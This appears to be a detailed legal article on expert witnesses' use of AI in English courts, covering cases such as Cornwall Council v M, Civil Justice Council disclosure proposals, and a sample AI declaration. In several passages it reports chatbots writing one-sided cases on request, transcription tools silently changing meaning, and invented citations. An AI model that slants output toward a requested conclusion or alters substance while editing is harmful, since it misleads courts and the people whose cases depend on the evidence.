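3M tried to have its own expert disqualified, and the homeowners then called him as their witness so that he could explain himself to the jury. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. The expert's use of ChatGPT may not explain the verdict, because other juries that did not hear about his report have disagreed about the same explosion. One cleared 3M in May 2026 (Martínez, 2026, *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*), while two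 others have found it partly responsible. The report is unlikely to have helped 3M, but nobody can say how much of the $61.5 million was due to it.

Some experts favoured the clients who paid them long before ChatGPT, but AI makes this easier because a chatbot will usually write the best case for whatever conclusion the user asks for. A junior engineer told to show that the client was 0% at fault might object, or at least mention the evidence on the other side. The same expert could ask a chatbot for a report finding 3M wholly at fault and get one that read just as well. Autenrieth's prompt would fail the test of independence in the 2014 Guidance.

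Most biased prompts are less obvious than his. A surgeon who asks an AI tool for "evidence that the delay caused the injury" will tend to get evidence that it did, and may not notice that studies finding no effect are missing. Every article in the answer may be genuine, so checking the citations would not reveal the omission.

Bias can also come from the material a model was trained on. The official guidance to judges warns that chatbots' answers about the law often draw heavily on American material, and the same could easily happen with professional standards. An answer that describes practice in the United States without identifying it as such does not help an English court decide whether a surgeon's care was acceptable.

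### Facts that go missing or change

Summaries and transcripts, two of the most common uses of AI, carry a risk that none of these American cases involved. Every summary leaves things out, and an expert who uses AI to write one relies on the tool for what is kept. If a single entry in a claimant's medical records mentions back pain a year before the accident, a summary could omit it without saying anything false, but an opinion based on that summary may be wrong.

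If an AI summary of records omits an entry, checking the citations will not reveal the omission, since every page reference in the summary may be correct. Only somebody who reads the records will find the entry, and the expert used the summary to avoid reading them all. The other side's expert may find it, but a case with a single joint expert has no second expert to do so.

AI transcription can also cause problems, although it looks safer because the tool only has to write down what people say. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents" and brings significant risks for family justice. The warning followed research by the law reform charity JUSTICE. *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (The Transparency Project, 2026) explains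 that the tools tend to fill in gaps and that the original recordings are not kept. A social worker who gives evidence months later may not recognise the written version of a meeting, especially if nobody checked it at the time.

The research concerned social workers employed by local authorities, who are usually not independent experts. But the experts in Bond Solon's survey use the same kind of product to record patients and claimants. One expert hoped the product would eventually fill in basic sections of the report automatically. If a transcript records that a patient "can" climb stairs when the patient said "can't", the patient and the expert may each be sure they are right, and the court cannot check if the recording no longer exists.

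### An opinion that is no longer the expert's own

*Cornwall Council v M* is the leading English example of an expert who relied too much on AI. The family court in Truro heard the case, which concerned the care of three children, in September 2026. The parents had physically abused two of the children and an older sibling over a long period. The father, who was likely to be deported, wanted relatives abroad to raise the children. The court had an independent social worker, Henrietta Coker, assess the parenting and the relatives who might become carers.

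Courts usually give considerable weight to an assessment of this kind, so they accept the expense and delay of ordering one even though the local authority has its own social workers. Coker submitted five assessments, including additions to earlier ones. The first did not mention AI. In the second, replying to questions, she said that she had made limited use of Copilot and had not used it for the analysis. She also said that she had checked the reports and accepted full responsibility for their contents.

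Her later reports contained sentences that Copilot appeared to have addressed to her. According to one, "this version" was half the length, avoided advocacy and was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another described some wording as balanced and said that it highlighted the change in circumstances since the previous assessment. Chatbots often add remarks like these when asked to rewrite text. As The Transparency Project points out, their presence suggests that she had not reviewed the text before sending it to the court.

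His Honour Judge Flexman objected to some of what she had done, but saw no significant issue with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or to help with spelling and grammar. He noted that it was a closed and secure tool, so confidential information would not become public. This does not address JUSTICE's concern about whether the transcript is accurate.

The judge was much less willing to accept the use of AI in the later reports. As So recounts, he found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's evidence and that he therefore could not give it considerable weight. The remarks left in the text show why wording is hard to separate from substance. Somebody has to decide which facts about a family to cut when halving an assessment, and how strongly to put each concern when making its tone balanced. Coker may have made those decisions herself and used Copilot only to carry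 them out, but the judge could not tell that from the reports.

The judge also considered that experts in family cases may already have to disclose AI use. The family courts' practice direction requires an expert to account for any third party's part in compiling the report, and he thought this could apply to AI as well as to people. He was interpreting a family rule, so the decision does not settle what PD 35 means in civil cases, but it gives some support to a civil judge who wants to read PD 35 broadly.

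Coker told the court that she had used Copilot, but this partial disclosure did not save her evidence. She had described her use as limited, and the later reports undermined that description. An inaccurate account of AI use can leave an expert in a worse position than saying nothing, because it gives the judge a reason to doubt everything else the expert says.

Checking the citations would not have helped the judge here. The danger is that experts outsource their opinions to AI, which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith put first in her speech. This can happen even when every fact in a report is accurate and every source is real.

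An American decision suggests that it matters whether an expert uses AI before or after forming an opinion. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a New York claim over an axe that came apart. The claimant's expert said that a safe design would have had a pin through the head and the handle. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to its handle. The defendant tried to exclude his evidence for that reason, among others, but the court allowed the evidence. The expert had already formed his opinion when he asked the question, so it could not have come from ChatGPT's answer.

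Most uses don't fall so clearly before or after the expert forms an opinion. One of Bond Solon's respondents uses ChatGPT as a "debating board" to challenge their own opinions, and another asks AI for variations on their conclusions but mostly keeps the original words. Like the axe expert, both start with their own view, but they consult AI before finishing the report. An expert who changes an opinion because a chatbot made a good argument may not be able to say how much of the final version is theirs.

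### How the failures came to light

In Minnesota, Texas and Truro, the experts' own documents revealed their use of AI. Hancock cited articles that anyone could search for, Autenrieth handed over a document that looked machine-generated, and Coker left Copilot's comments in her reports. In *Weber*, the expert mentioned it himself. Only Hancock's report would have failed a citation check.

An expert who uses AI just as heavily but proofreads the result leaves none of these traces, so the small number of known cases is poor evidence that the problem is rare. It will probably become worse evidence over time, because as models invent fewer articles, opponents will lose the clue that is easiest to find. One-sided prompts, missing entries and borrowed opinions will be no easier to detect from the report alone.

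## Which uses of AI would have to be declared

In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council (CJC) recommended that experts declare their use of AI only where it has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the report, meaning its facts, analysis and opinions, not its spelling, layout or transcription. In February it had proposed that experts explain every use except administrative ones. Judges and opponents depend on experts to disclose their use of AI because a report rarely shows how much AI contributed to it.

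### The February proposal

The working group had asked to look at experts' use of AI, and it covered the subject in two paragraphs of the Civil Justice Council's interim report.

In paragraph 8.1 the group gave two reasons why experts might need to disclose AI use: the level playing field between experts and the risk of false evidence. For the second, it cited *Kohls v Ellison*, the Minnesota case about invented articles. The example is imperfect, because disclosing the use of GPT-4o would not have removed the false citations from Jeff Hancock's statement, though it might have led the lawyers who filed it to check them.

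In paragraph 8.2, the group proposed amending the expert's statement of truth in Practice Direction 35 (PD 35) so that experts would explain how they had used AI and identify the tools. They would not have to mention administrative uses, which the group defined as correcting spelling or grammar, transcribing, formatting and providing accessibility software. The definition also required that the software "otherwise does not generate substantive content". A grammar checker that changes the meaning of a sentence would therefore not be exempt.

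Paragraphs 8.1 and 8.2 are hard to reconcile. In 8.1, the group doubted that experts should always have to disclose using AI for research or to extract material from long documents. Under 8.2, experts would have had to explain both uses, because neither is administrative. The group's members also disagreed about whether lawyers' AI research software should concern the group.

The proposal would have been simple to follow, because experts can usually remember whether they used AI for something other than spelling, and they would not have had to decide whether it made any difference. But the duty would also have covered many trivial uses. An expert who typed a question into a search engine and read the AI summary above the results would have had to explain having done so.

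The requirement would also have covered much more than chatbots. The group described AI as systems said to perform tasks that require "intelligence", such as reasoning, problem solving and learning, and particularly emphasised generative AI. Under that description, an engineer's crack-detection software and a radiologist's scan-reading program could count. The group asked consultees whether "artificial intelligence" was clear enough to use in a rule.

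### From the consultation to the October recommendation

The consultation closed on 14 April 2026, according to Kennedys. When it opened, Pinsent Masons reported a comment that the consultation should produce sensible guardrails but needed precision.

In July the group published the outcome and favoured "proportionate transparency" for experts. The word "proportionate" suggests that it was already moving away from a duty to explain every use. Local Government Lawyer reports that the group supported leaving the rules on lawyers' drafting as they were, but had not decided about witnesses of fact. It was exploring whether any form of disclosure would help the administration of justice or merely complicate it.

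The group's summary of the responses also used the word "influence", which has since caused the most difficulty. As quoted by Legal Futures, the summary reported concerns that AI tools could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that might not be immediately apparent. Those concerns were mainly about witness statements. In February the group had written of AI generating content, but by October its test was whether AI had "generated or influenced" it.

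Carolino reports that the group's reasons in October were much the same as in February. The important change is that the duty in the October recommendation, as Local Government Lawyer describes it, depends on whether AI affected the report, not just on whether the expert used it. Suppose an expert asks a chatbot to criticise a finished draft, finds the criticisms weak and changes nothing. The expert would have had to explain this under the February proposal, but would probably have nothing to declare under the October recommendation, because the chatbot did not affect the report.

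### Why witnesses of fact, experts and lawyers have different rules

The council also applies the words "generated or influenced" to witnesses of fact. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI did *not* generate or influence the substantive content of their statement, whereas an expert could use AI in this way if they explained its use.

The reason is that the court wants a witness of fact to tell it what they remember, and the rules already require the statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. In February the group proposed that, for statements prepared for trial, lawyers should certify that AI had not generated the content. The certificate would expressly cover "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". According to Legal Futures, the October version is meant to secure the integrity of the evidence and keep it in the witness's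 own words. It would not ban any particular tool, so a witness could still dictate a statement to transcription software.

AI can spoil this kind of evidence without inventing anything. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a recent criminal case, *R v Gibson*, in which a police officer used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", with the stated goal of achieving the highest sentence and making a judge weep. The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the judge could not tell how much of its emotional force came from the victim rather than Copilot. A claimant in a civil case who asks a chatbot to make an account of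 their pain more moving creates the same problem.

The court needs an expert to give an opinion within their expertise, with reasons that the other side can test. Such evidence does not depend on memory in the way that a witness of fact's does. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council accepted that expert evidence "may properly include AI generated material", provided that the expert identifies and explains the use. For example, a forensic accountant might use AI to sort a million transactions, too many for anyone to read in the time available. If the accountant can explain and check the method, the result may be better evidence than a small sample sorted by hand, but a rule like the one for witnesses of fact would exclude it.

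Lawyers would not have to declare using AI to write statements of case, which set out a party's claim or defence, or skeleton arguments, which outline its legal submissions. The group's main reason was that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for the document and answers to a regulator. It also thought it would soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer had used AI, because suppliers are building it into ordinary legal software. A declaration might then lead to more questions for the court and more delay. The Bar Council agreed that these documents needed no new rules, since barristers must already follow their regulator's code of conduct.

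Regulation does not explain the difference between lawyers and experts very well. The lawyers in *Ayinde* were regulated but still cited non-existent cases to a court, and the group acknowledged that many experts also answer to a professional regulator.

The difference between argument and evidence is a better explanation. A judge can look up the cases in a skeleton argument and decide whether the argument is right, so it hardly matters who wrote it. But a judge without a surgeon's training cannot work out alone whether an operation caused an injury, so needs to know if the opinion came from somewhere other than the surgeon. The interim report's summary supports this explanation, describing the uses that should require a declaration as essentially those that generate "evidence on which the court is being asked to rely".

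The exemption for lawyers depends on their role. Legal Futures notes that a lawyer who gives a statement as a witness of fact would have to make the same declaration as any other witness.

An expert may also have to declare a lawyer's use of AI. At least one solicitor has sent an expert a draft report written by AI. The October test concerns the content of the report, so on its natural reading, an expert who adopted part of such a draft would have to declare the AI's contribution even if they had not used AI themselves. Experts can only declare what they know about, so they have good reason to ask the solicitor how any draft or chronology was made.

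### A surgeon who uses AI in five ways

Suppose a man breaks a bone in his wrist. The hospital misses the fracture for three months, and he later develops arthritis in the joint. He sues the hospital. His solicitor asks an orthopaedic surgeon whether prompt treatment would have prevented the arthritis, and sends her 3,000 pages of medical records.

She uses AI to fix her spelling, transcribe her dictation, summarise the records, find relevant literature and draft the paragraph on causation, which says whether the delay caused the arthritis. The two versions of the test treat these uses as follows.

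| Use of AI | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing spelling | Nothing to explain | Nothing to declare |
| Transcribing dictation | Nothing to explain | Nothing to declare |
| Summarising 3,000 pages of records | Explain the use and name the tool | Depends on how far she relied on the summary |
| Finding literature | Explain the use and name the tool | Unclear if the search changed her opinion |
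| Drafting the causation paragraph | Explain the use and name the tool | Declare |

The surgeon's use of software for spelling and dictation is exempt under both versions as long as the software does nothing else. If she dictates that prompt treatment "could" have prevented the arthritis and the software changes this to "would", neither version exempts it, because the substance of her evidence has changed. Civil courts usually decide causation by asking whether something is more likely than not, so the new word turns a possibility into the answer the claimant needs. Requiring a declaration would not help in practice, because the surgeon would correct the change if she noticed it and would have no reason to declare it if she didn't.

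The summary is harder to classify. If she reads all 3,000 pages and uses the summary only to find entries again, AI has saved her time without affecting the report. If she reads only the summary and the pages it mentions, the software has determined which facts she bases her opinion on, and she should declare it. She should also declare it if she copies the AI's chronology into her report, even after checking every date, because AI generated part of the content.

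Many experts will rely partly on an AI summary of the medical records. An expert might read the summary first and then go through the records quickly, paying most attention to the entries it mentioned. If she overlooks an earlier injury to the wrist she is assessing, she may not know whether she would have noticed it without the summary. The February proposal would have required her only to explain what she did. She has to decide under the October recommendation whether the summary influenced her, and if she is cautious she will say that it did.

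The literature search raises a different problem. Suppose the tool finds six studies, four of which she already knows, and she reads them all. If her opinion stays the same, it is hard to say that AI influenced it. But one of the unfamiliar studies might persuade her that this kind of fracture often leads to arthritis even after prompt treatment. AI would then literally have influenced her opinion, because she would not have found the study without it.

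It seems excessive to make an expert declare that she used AI to find a study if she has read it and can defend her use of it. A librarian or a colleague could have recommended the same study, and nobody would expect her to mention them. The other side can read the study too. They would have more reason to know about the search if she had asked only for studies that supported the claimant, since her report would not show which studies had been left out.

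Guidance for experts also treats research more leniently than drafting. Simmons & Simmons' *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI* describes guidance that sorts uses of AI by risk. Research tools that may use AI, document organisation and spelling checks are low risk, and experts may not need to disclose them. Using AI to analyse data, generate content for the report or help form the opinion is high risk, and calls for much more human oversight and transparency. Under this guidance, the surgeon's literature search would be low risk and her causation paragraph high risk.

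She would have to declare the causation paragraph under either version. Rewriting it would not change that if she kept the AI's reasons, because AI would still have influenced the content. She has a better argument for not declaring it if she first dictated her full opinion and reasons and asked AI only to turn them into readable prose, because the substance would then be hers. But *Cornwall Council v M* shows how hard it is for a judge to separate wording from substance afterwards, so she would be wise to declare it anyway.

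If the man had some of his treatment in Poland, the surgeon might use AI to translate the records from there. Translation is not on the council's list of administrative uses, and she would be relying on the translation for facts. The group suggested in February that parties might use publicly available machine translation for witness statements if they identified the tool, so that others could check the result. The same approach would work well for medical records.

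The hospital's doctors may also have used AI to write their notes. Read literally, the October test could then apply to the surgeon's report even if she used no AI herself. The group is unlikely to have meant this, because its declaration for witnesses of fact concerns AI used to prepare the statement, and it wants experts to make a similar one. If any AI use in the underlying records counted, nearly every medical report might soon need a declaration.

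### Whether "influenced" has a clear limit

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' complaints that the word is too vague and could cover even routine preparation and research. They were discussing witnesses of fact, but the expert's declaration depends on the same word, and the surgeon's literature search shows that their concern is justified.

According to Legal Futures, the working group's answer is to base the rule on what AI contributed to the document, not on whether AI was used or which tool was chosen. This deals with part of the objection. Nobody would have to draw up a list of products that count as AI, which would be out of date within months, and experts would not have to find out whether a search engine or word processor contains AI if it had no effect on the report. An expert might have to declare using a chatbot to draft an opinion,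 but not using the same chatbot to correct punctuation.

The answer does not specify how much influence is enough. It also makes the expert's task harder in one way. The February proposal required experts to remember what they did with AI, and the October recommendation also requires them to judge what they would have written without it. That is difficult because an expert who read an AI summary before forming a view cannot form the view again without having read it.

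The declaration is meant to let others test the expert's evidence, so "influenced" could be limited to uses of AI that the other side would need to know about to test it properly. The surgeon would then declare a summary that she read instead of the records, or a literature search that might have left out studies against her. She would not need to declare an ordinary literature search or a summary that she used only as an index to the records.

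The Civil Procedure Rule Committee could achieve much the same result by requiring a declaration only where AI had *materially* influenced the content. That word has no precise limit either, but experts and judges are used to it. PD 35 already requires experts to set out the facts and instructions that are "material" to their opinions. The Expert Witness Institute says the council wants to add good practice guidelines to its 2014 Guidance. Those guidelines could give examples of material influence, which would help experts more than the word "materially" alone.

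Vagueness is a more serious problem for witnesses of fact than for experts. Suppose a witness asked a chatbot to explain a contract before writing a statement about how the parties negotiated it. The witness must declare that AI did not influence the statement, but may not know whether it did. An expert who is unsure can mention the use and explain it. Doing so may lead to a few extra questions in cross-examination, but does not prevent the expert from giving evidence.

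### Wider and narrower versions of the test

In her speech, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith warned about AI that "may directly or even indirectly" shape an expert's evidence. Her warning was broader than the recommendation, which is limited to substantive content and does not mention indirect influence. Her wording also covers uses whose effect is uncertain, because it includes the word "may".

The surgeon's literature search would fall within the judge's phrase if it led her to a study that changed her opinion. The summary she read before going through the records would also fall within it. Smith did not ask experts to declare every punctuation correction, but an expert who follows her wording will disclose some uses of AI that the recommended rule might not require them to disclose.

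Broad wording does less harm in a speech than in a rule. Smith was giving advice, and an expert who discloses too much because of it breaks no rule. If her wording were a binding rule, an expert who disclosed too little because they misjudged a remote influence could be criticised or lose credibility. Her version is safer to follow for a report that may reach trial after the rule takes effect, because it should also satisfy the recommended test.

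Some press accounts of the test are wrong. When the interim report came out, the Law Gazette wrote that witness statements and expert reports might both need declarations that they were "not generated with the help of AI". That was roughly the proposal for witness statements, but experts would have had to explain their use of AI. An expert who relied on the article might have given up a useful tool unnecessarily.

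The recommendation sets no minimum length for AI-generated text, although others have suggested that the duty applies only when AI produces a "significant chunk" of a report. The surgeon's report might be 40 pages long, but the case could depend on her one sentence saying that prompt treatment would probably have prevented the arthritis. If that sentence came from AI, she would have to declare it even if she wrote the rest herself.

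## What a declaration says and when it is made

An expert makes an AI declaration when signing the report, but what the expert can truthfully declare depends on decisions made weeks earlier. For example, an orthopaedic surgeon advising on a missed wrist fracture cannot declare that she was permitted to use AI on the medical records if she never asked whether she could upload them, and she cannot reliably describe how she used it if she kept no notes.

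### The talk with the instructing solicitor

The surgeon's solicitor has sent her 3,000 pages about one man's health. Many free AI tools offer no confidentiality, and the Academy of Experts warns that their providers often keep the right to use uploaded material to improve the product. If she uploaded the papers, the claimant could also lose legal professional privilege, the right to keep certain legal communications and preparations for a case private. That right belongs to the claimant, so the surgeon should not risk it on her own initiative. The Academy's guidance treats putting confidential case material into a public AI tool as prohibited.

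A secure tool solves much, but not all, of this problem. Data protection law gives health information extra protection, and the surgeon must comply with it herself. Her hospital may have a secure AI system that staff can use for patients but not for private court work. A publisher's licence may forbid subscribers from uploading its journal articles. Under the court rules, a party may generally use documents disclosed by the other side only for the case itself, and letting a software company train AI on them would be hard to justify under that rule.

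The surgeon can check some of these points alone, but only the solicitor is likely to know whether the client has agreed to the use of AI or a court order restricts it. Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, describes a practice note on AI that the solicitors' professional body published in October 2026. Under the note, using client information in a way that could breach confidentiality, including to train AI, is likely to need the client's specific consent. Consent is probably not needed to use a firm's own secure system where nobody trains AI on the data. The note is for solicitors, but a solicitor who has promised a client that no AI provider will train on the file needs to know how the expert plans to use their copy.

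An expert's instructions may not mention AI simply because the solicitor reused an old letter. This helps to explain why Mrs Justice Joanna Smith advised experts to raise their intended use of AI even if their instructions do not mention it. Kennedys recommend that lawyers give their experts clear instructions on AI.

The Academy asks for slightly less than Smith. It advises experts to tell the solicitor about any high-risk use beforehand and to go ahead only if neither the solicitor nor the client objects. Experts may not need to mention a low-risk use, but should be ready to explain it in cross-examination. The Academy also suggests getting the solicitor's general consent to low-risk uses at the start. One email would do that, and would also satisfy Smith's advice if it listed the uses.

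A solicitor can refuse to allow AI, and the surgeon must then work without it or turn down the case. A solicitor who does allow it cannot tell her to conceal its use from a court that needs to know, because her duty to the court comes first.

### The solicitor who insisted on an AI draft

Sometimes the solicitor, rather than the expert, wants to use AI. In November 2025 Mr Justice Waksman told Bond Solon's conference about a solicitor who had insisted on giving an expert a draft report generated by AI. According to the Law Society Gazette, the judge called this "a gross breach of duty on the part of the solicitor".

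He also could not see how an expert could properly accept such a draft, even if the expert only wanted to avoid a row and meant to dispose of the draft soon afterwards.

A surgeon who has read a draft fluently arguing that the delay caused the arthritis cannot go back to considering the question as if she had not, even if she throws the draft away. The draft would also count as part of her instructions, so she might have to mention it in her report even if she ignored it. She would do better to refuse the draft without reading it and ask for the records and a list of questions.

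A chronology that the solicitor made with AI is less troubling than a draft report, because it organises facts that the surgeon can check against the records, while a draft report answers the question that the court wants her to answer. Waksman made a similar distinction for experts' own use of AI, telling them to "steer clear" of using it to answer the questions that are their job to answer. He said much the same of judges, who have no duty to disclose their use of AI but must make sure that the judgment is theirs alone.

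### How the Academy sorts uses by risk

The Academy published its guidance on 30 January 2026, nine months before the council's final report. It divides uses of AI into low-risk, high-risk and prohibited, and adds a table of examples with a finer scale. The examples include:

| Rating | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Very low | Basic internet searches; checking spelling and grammar |
| Low | Transcribing meetings; organising documents; summarising documents that are not sensitive |
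| Medium | Research on familiar topics; drafting illustrative diagrams |
| High | Analysis that partly informs the opinion; drafting background sections; modelling hypothetical scenarios |
| Extreme | Drafting substantive analysis or opinion |
| Prohibited | Writing the whole report, even if the expert edits it afterwards; putting confidential case data into a public tool |

The surgeon could easily misclassify her summary of the medical records. The Academy lists summarising as low-risk, but only where it is unlikely to amount to material analysis on which the opinion will rest. The guidance also gives two examples of high-risk use that may apply to her: putting sensitive personal data into an AI tool, and using AI to help form an opinion that is likely to have an important effect on somebody's health or finances. The second example describes most opinions in injury claims. She should therefore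 treat the summary as high-risk, tell her solicitor about it and keep a record of her prompts.

The guidance is less clear about using AI to draft an opinion. The main text lists this as high-risk, which implies that an expert may do it with enough care, but the table rates it as extreme and adds that the opinion must be the expert's own. The best way to reconcile the two is to allow experts to use AI for analysis they can examine and explain, such as a calculation, but not to answer the question in their instructions. On that reading, the surgeon should not ask AI whether the delay caused the arthritis and then adopt its reasons.

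The Academy also expects experts to choose a tool suited to the task. For example, it says a tool trained on medical literature is likely to help a medical expert more reliably than a general one such as ChatGPT. The surgeon should understand what information the tool processes and what its limits are, and be able to explain why she chose it. The Academy recommends using the latest version, and because providers keep updating their tools, she should note which version she used and when.

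### Checking the output and keeping a record

The Academy tells experts to check AI output for errors and fabrications by comparing it, and any sources it cites, with known facts and data. The amount of checking should depend on the risk. A summary that informs an expert's opinion needs testing, while software that sorts documents into folders is unlikely to need it.

Omissions in an AI chronology are harder to find than errors, because the surgeon cannot find them by checking the pages it cites. If she reads a random 300 of the 3,000 pages, she can learn whether the tool often misses things, but she has only a one in ten chance of seeing any particular page, so she would probably miss an earlier injury that is mentioned only once. Searching all the records for words such as "wrist" and "fracture" is more likely to find it, unless the entry is handwritten or uses different words. She should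 read every page for the period that matters most.

The Academy asks experts to record why they decided to use AI, why they chose the tool and which parts of the work they used it for. While they work, they should note how they used the tool and its output, what problems arose and what safeguards they applied. For high-risk uses, they should also keep the specific instructions or prompts. The record should let a court understand why the expert took each step. Experts should be prepared to disclose it in the proceedings, though this does not settle whether the other side can insist on seeing the prompts.

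Experts should keep their drafts as well. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* describes *Godwin v Godwin*, a High Court case of April 2026 about witnesses of fact. The defendant and his former wife said they had written their own statements in Word and then used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. But the original drafts were missing, and the court questioned whether the statements were in the witnesses' own words. If their account was true, the drafts might have settled the question.

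The surgeon can protect herself in the same way by saving her dictation before AI edits it. Anyone who later doubts whether the opinion is hers can compare the two versions. An expert who works with a team also needs to know how its members used AI. If a junior colleague sorted the records with Copilot, the surgeon will have to answer for it, so the Academy advises discussing AI with the team early.

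The Academy suggests that experts go back to the solicitor if an AI tool produces unexpected analysis, or to discuss how far they are relying on AI and what prompts to use. Discussing prompts is risky because a solicitor who suggests a better prompt may be steering the evidence. Changing "did the delay cause the arthritis?" to "how did the delay cause the arthritis?", for example, assumes the answer the claimant wants. Experts can tell the solicitor what they asked, but they should write the questions themselves.

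### What the declaration contains

The Academy's guidance advises experts to find out whether they must disclose their use of AI, and says that disclosure may be wise even if the requirement is unclear. Simmons & Simmons, the law firm whose partner Minesh Tanna led the work on the guidance, goes further and suggests that a report should usually set out how and why the expert used AI, unless the risk was very low.

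The council's recommendation is more definite about when an expert must make a declaration than about its wording. So reports Smith's list of what a declaration may include: the method, confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, in exceptional cases, the tool. Until there is a rule, this list is the best guide to what a court is likely to want.

The description of the method is the most useful part of a declaration. It should identify the task, the material the expert gave the tool, and how she used and checked the output. An opponent who knows that the surgeon relied on an AI chronology for records before the accident can look for gaps in those years, whereas a bare statement that she "used AI" would leave the opponent to search the whole report for a weakness. The judge can also see from the method how much of the work the expert did herself.

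An expert who confirms that her use of AI was appropriate commits to a position that others can challenge. The confirmation is of little use without a reason, because an expert who carelessly chose a poor tool could make the same statement. A useful reason explains why the tool suited the task. For example, a surgeon might say that AI was suitable for preparing a chronology because every entry gave a page number that she could check. That reason would not justify asking a general chatbot to estimate the claimant's chance of developing arthritis, because she could not check the estimate against a cited page.

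"Appropriate" could also mean lawful. Smith's phrase "for that purpose" suggests she was thinking mainly about whether the tool suited the task, but a reader of a medical report will also want to know that the claimant's records stayed confidential. A sentence on the solicitor's agreement and the security of the tool would cover this.

### Whether to name the tool

In February, the working group proposed that experts should always name the AI tools they used. Smith's word "exceptionally" was a retreat from that proposal. By then the group had also rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer.

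Naming the tool helps the other side find out whether it was secure, whether it was designed for the task and what mistakes it is known to make. In *Cornwall Council v M*, the judge could accept some uses of Copilot partly because he knew it was a closed and secure system. The other side also needs the tool's name and version to repeat an analysis. Giving the name takes only a few words, and any competent cross-examiner will ask for it anyway.

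The tool's name is also less informative than it seems. The same product may be secure under a hospital's contract but not on a free personal account. A well-known name could reassure a judge who should be asking how the expert checked the output, and an unfamiliar one could raise suspicion for no good reason. An expert may not know which model runs inside a word processor or a records system. Legal Futures reported that, for witnesses of fact, the group cared about the result rather than the tool. The same reasoning applies to a chronology that anyone can check against the records.

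The argument for leaving the tool's name optional is much weaker when the tool's output is the evidence. If a surgeon used software to measure the narrowing of the wrist joint on a scan, the measurement's reliability depends on the software, and the other side cannot investigate the software without knowing its name. A rule could require the name where others cannot check the output against its source, and leave it optional elsewhere. Until then, most experts would lose nothing by naming the tool.

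### A vague declaration and a better one

Suppose the surgeon ends her report with this:

> I used AI tools to help prepare this report. I have reviewed all of the output and take full responsibility for the contents.

Both sentences may be true, but they would be equally true whether AI improved two paragraphs or wrote forty pages. The hospital's lawyers cannot tell from them which parts to test or whether the expert read the records. "Reviewed" could mean an afternoon with the original documents or a quick look at the screen. Henrietta Coker gave a similar assurance in *Cornwall*, but it did not save her evidence.

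A better declaration describes what she did. The one below is an illustration, with invented details, and not an official form.

> I used an AI tool for three tasks, with my instructing solicitor's prior agreement. First, the tool produced a chronology, with page references, from the 3,000 pages of medical records my solicitor sent me. I read every page it cited and all 410 pages dated after the injury. I searched the remaining pages for "wrist", "fracture" and "arthritis" and read each page that the search found. I did not read the rest. The chronology had omitted a 2019 X-ray of the same wrist, which I discuss in paragraph 18. Second, I asked the tool for studies on both sides of the question whether delayed treatment leads to arthritis. I read the six it found, then searched a medical database myself and found two more. I discuss all eight in paragraph 26. Third, I dictated my opinion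 on causation, with my reasons, and the tool edited the dictation to produce paragraphs 31 to 34. I compared the two versions and corrected a sentence in which "could" had become "would". I considered AI appropriate for these tasks because I could check its output against the records, the studies and my dictation. I used [name and version] in [month and year], on an account whose terms forbid the provider to train on my documents. I have kept my prompts, the chronology and my drafts.

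The declaration takes up less than a page and helps the other side check the surgeon's work. The hospital's lawyers now know that she left some pages unread, and can look in them for a handwritten note or a complaint of "hand pain" that her search would have missed. They can also read the eight studies and look for others. The declaration helps the surgeon too, since the missed X-ray and the corrected sentence show that she checked the output. She does not mention the software that fixed her spelling, because the recommendation would not require it.

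The expert has some choice about how much to include. For example, her paragraph on the literature may go further than the rule would require, but she can easily justify it in a case that depends on what the studies show. Attaching every prompt to the report would be excessive and could make it harder to notice her admission that she did not read all the records.

### Keeping the declaration up to date

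A declaration describes the report as it stood when the expert signed it. The surgeon may later answer the hospital's written questions, agree a joint statement with its expert or write a supplementary report. If AI affects the content of any of these, she should say so in that document. Otherwise her later documents could undermine the declaration, as Coker's did.

The surgeon should also correct the declaration if she discovers it was wrong, for instance because a colleague used AI without telling her. If the mistake changes her opinion on something material, the existing rules require her to tell the parties without delay.

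In November 2026, Smith called on experts to start disclosing AI use immediately, but she did not expressly tell those who had already served reports to add a declaration. If the case is still awaiting trial, an expert who knows that AI shaped an important part of a served report should raise it with the solicitor and offer a short supplementary statement. The statement will be easier to write while the prompts and drafts still exist.

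## How AI-assisted evidence is tested and what follows if use was hidden

An AI declaration helps the other side only if they can follow it up. In the case of the missed wrist fracture, the hospital's lawyers can send the surgeon written questions, have their own expert discuss the case with her, apply to see her AI records and cross-examine her at trial. They can do all this even if she declared nothing, but they will need some reason to suspect she used AI.

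### Written questions to the expert

Rule 35.6, in the Ministry of Justice's text of Part 35, lets the hospital send the surgeon written questions about her report. The questions must be proportionate. The hospital can send them only once, within 28 days of receiving the report, and only to clarify it, unless the claimant agrees otherwise or the court allows it. Her answers become part of her report. If she does not answer, the court can stop the claimant from relying on her evidence, from recovering her fees from the hospital, or both.

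Good questions are easy to write when the expert has made a detailed declaration. If the surgeon declared that she searched the older records for three words and left the rest unread, the hospital can ask whether she has now read them and whether they change her opinion. If her report does not mention AI, she might object that "Did you use AI?" investigates rather than seeks clarification. The hospital could more safely ask how she prepared her chronology and whether she read every record it summarises. PD 35 already requires her to identify the material she relied on, and she could hardly answer these questions honestly without mentioning the software.

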